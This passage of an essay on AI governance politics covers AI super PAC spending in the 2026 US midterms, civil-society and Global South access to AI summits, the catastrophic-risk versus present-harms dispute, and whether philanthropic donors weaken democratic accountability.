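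AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterm cycle. Shortly before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win.

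Despite these results, the money may still have been useful to the donors. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent on defeating Bores may hesitate to write an AI bill, and Leading the Future still had about $20 million left. But philanthropy is now by far the larger source of money on the safety side. Coefficient expects to commit more than ten times as much to AI safety in 2026 as all AI super PACs spent on those 68 seats.

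### Who gets into the summits

Governments decide which outside groups can attend the AI summits, and they have gradually let more in. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compares three of the meetings. At Bletchley Park there was little room for civil society. The Paris organisers set up a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders, with mixed results, but restricted access to the main event. The New Delhi organisers included civil-society sessions in the official programme but kept civil society out on the day Narendra Modi spoke.

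Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", because groups get more invitations to speak but still have almost no say over the agenda or the declaration. Each host also starts afresh, so a small organisation can't plan its work or travel budget far ahead. Two of the authors work at a university centre in Delhi and two at an international human-rights network, and together their organisations held a side event there for more than 400 people. They know the problem at first hand, but they also have an interest in better access.

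A bigger summit programme can make it harder for groups to achieve anything. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), by the British digital-rights group Global Partners Digital, describes a New Delhi summit that covered almost every AI topic, which scattered the people who might have formed a coalition. The group wanted civil society to choose a few achievable aims for the next two years, such as red lines, transparency guidelines and standard ways to report incidents. Many AI safety groups also want these things.

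### Participation from Africa, Asia and Latin America

Many groups in poorer countries can't afford to attend, and the rules they live under often come from elsewhere. Okolo and Raji (2026) point out in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are spreading as models, although most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America had no part in writing them. About 13 African countries had published AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. The African Union's 2024 strategy includes environmental damage and the erosion of African values among its main categories of risk, but neither is prominent in the documents from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

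In Africa, this work lacks money more than it lacks interested people. The Global Center on AI Governance collected data on 41 African countries and found universities, companies and civil-society organisations working on responsible AI in 30 of them. In Senegal, for example, a youth consultation fed into the national AI strategy. But African research centres rarely get money for long studies, and even papers about Africa tend to cite research from richer countries. The Global Center also wants more African work on long-term and existential risks, so concern about these risks is not limited to rich countries.

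The Canadian, British, Swedish and German governments fund several of the programmes that support these groups. The groups are therefore more exposed than Epoch AI to changes in government priorities, and these are not their own governments. Private donors have filled little of the gap. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a $10–30 million Coefficient programme on AI and health, with a particular focus on poorer countries. That is at most 3% of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety this year.

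Finlay and Bogantes Zamora have proposed a trust fund to help governments, researchers and civil-society groups with little money take part in the UN's Global Dialogue, modelled on the fund that pays for experts from developing countries to attend IPCC meetings. It would be cheap next to the sums above, and it would help most when the Dialogue meets in New York, an expensive city far from most of the people concerned. The proposal doesn't settle who would pay. If technology companies or their founders did, the fund would face the same questions about donors as the UN scientific panel. Hickok and colleagues warn that paying for travel isn't enough, since some people who attended in New Delhi still had no influence.

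### Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Outside groups disagree about what to ask governments to do. Some put catastrophic risk first, because a disaster that kills millions of people or ends human control can't be undone. Others put discrimination, surveillance, working conditions or access to the technology first, because these already affect people and there is evidence about how to deal with them.

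The quarrel became bitter in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days. They said the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored real ones, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. In May, Geoffrey Hinton said the concerns of Gebru and other critics were less existentially serious than the prospect of machines taking over.

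Safety campaigners make the opposite complaint, mostly about summits such as the one in Paris, where they felt other topics had crowded out frontier risks.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or described its possible benefits. Participants then said how worried they were about various risks.

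Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, they were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and so worry less about one danger when they worry more about another.

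But critics such as Gebru were also concerned about politicians, journalists and donors, whose time and money are limited. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, the institute kept its work on weapons and loss of control and dropped bias. This shows that government attention can work differently from public worry. Safety campaigners may not have caused the change, since the government had its own reasons for preferring security to questions about discrimination. Donors face a similar choice, because a dollar that Coefficient spends on research into rogue AI can't also pay for a study of hiring software.

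Despite their quarrel, the two camps have interests in common. Compulsory audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection would help to reveal biased systems as well as dangerous ones. The civil-society groups that ranked proposals after the Paris summit put binding red lines and independent audits at the top.

### Should unelected groups keep an issue alive?

People choose governments partly to decide which problems matter most. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump won. On this view, donors who then spend hundreds of millions of dollars to keep AI safety proposals ready until the government is interested again are giving the cause an advantage that most losing causes can't afford. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) objects that a tiny number of rich companies and people drown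 out everyone else. It counts over $180 million from AI companies (including Anthropic), executives and investors to political groups. The report is about elections, but its objection also applies to a small circle of grant advisers.

The defenders reasonably reply that few Americans chose a president because of AI policy, so a vote for Trump wasn't a vote to forget about safety. Outside groups also can't pass laws, and any government can turn them down, as the British government did when it refused the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI proposed. Democracies have often needed people who wouldn't drop a subject. The Natural Resources Defense Council, for example, sued over the ozone layer when the Reagan administration would have preferred to leave it alone.

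Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, defends donors in *Just Giving* (2018), a book otherwise critical of them. Foundations answer to neither customers nor voters, which he finds hard to reconcile with democracy. But he argues that this also lets them pay for long, risky experiments that companies and elected officials would avoid. If an experiment works, the public can adopt it through ordinary politics.

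Reich's argument supports paying for research, draft laws and campaigns, because elected politicians still choose what to do with them. It is less convincing when a donor also pays for the staff who advise those politicians. It is weakest for Harris and Deb's 2024 plan for philanthropists to set up an interim international AI institution without waiting for governments, which would coordinate talks between governments and develop norms for them. The institution would be quicker to set up than a treaty, but if officials came to rely on its norms, voters would have no way to dismiss the people who paid for it. Deb was a managing director at Omidyar Network, the kind of philanthropic organisation that would have been asked to pay.

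The argument about elections also looks different from outside the United States. The American government has more power than any other over frontier AI, but people in Senegal can't vote it out, and they have no more control over Coefficient Giving. An elected government that ignores the risks of AI is therefore no more accountable to them than a foundation that worries about those risks.
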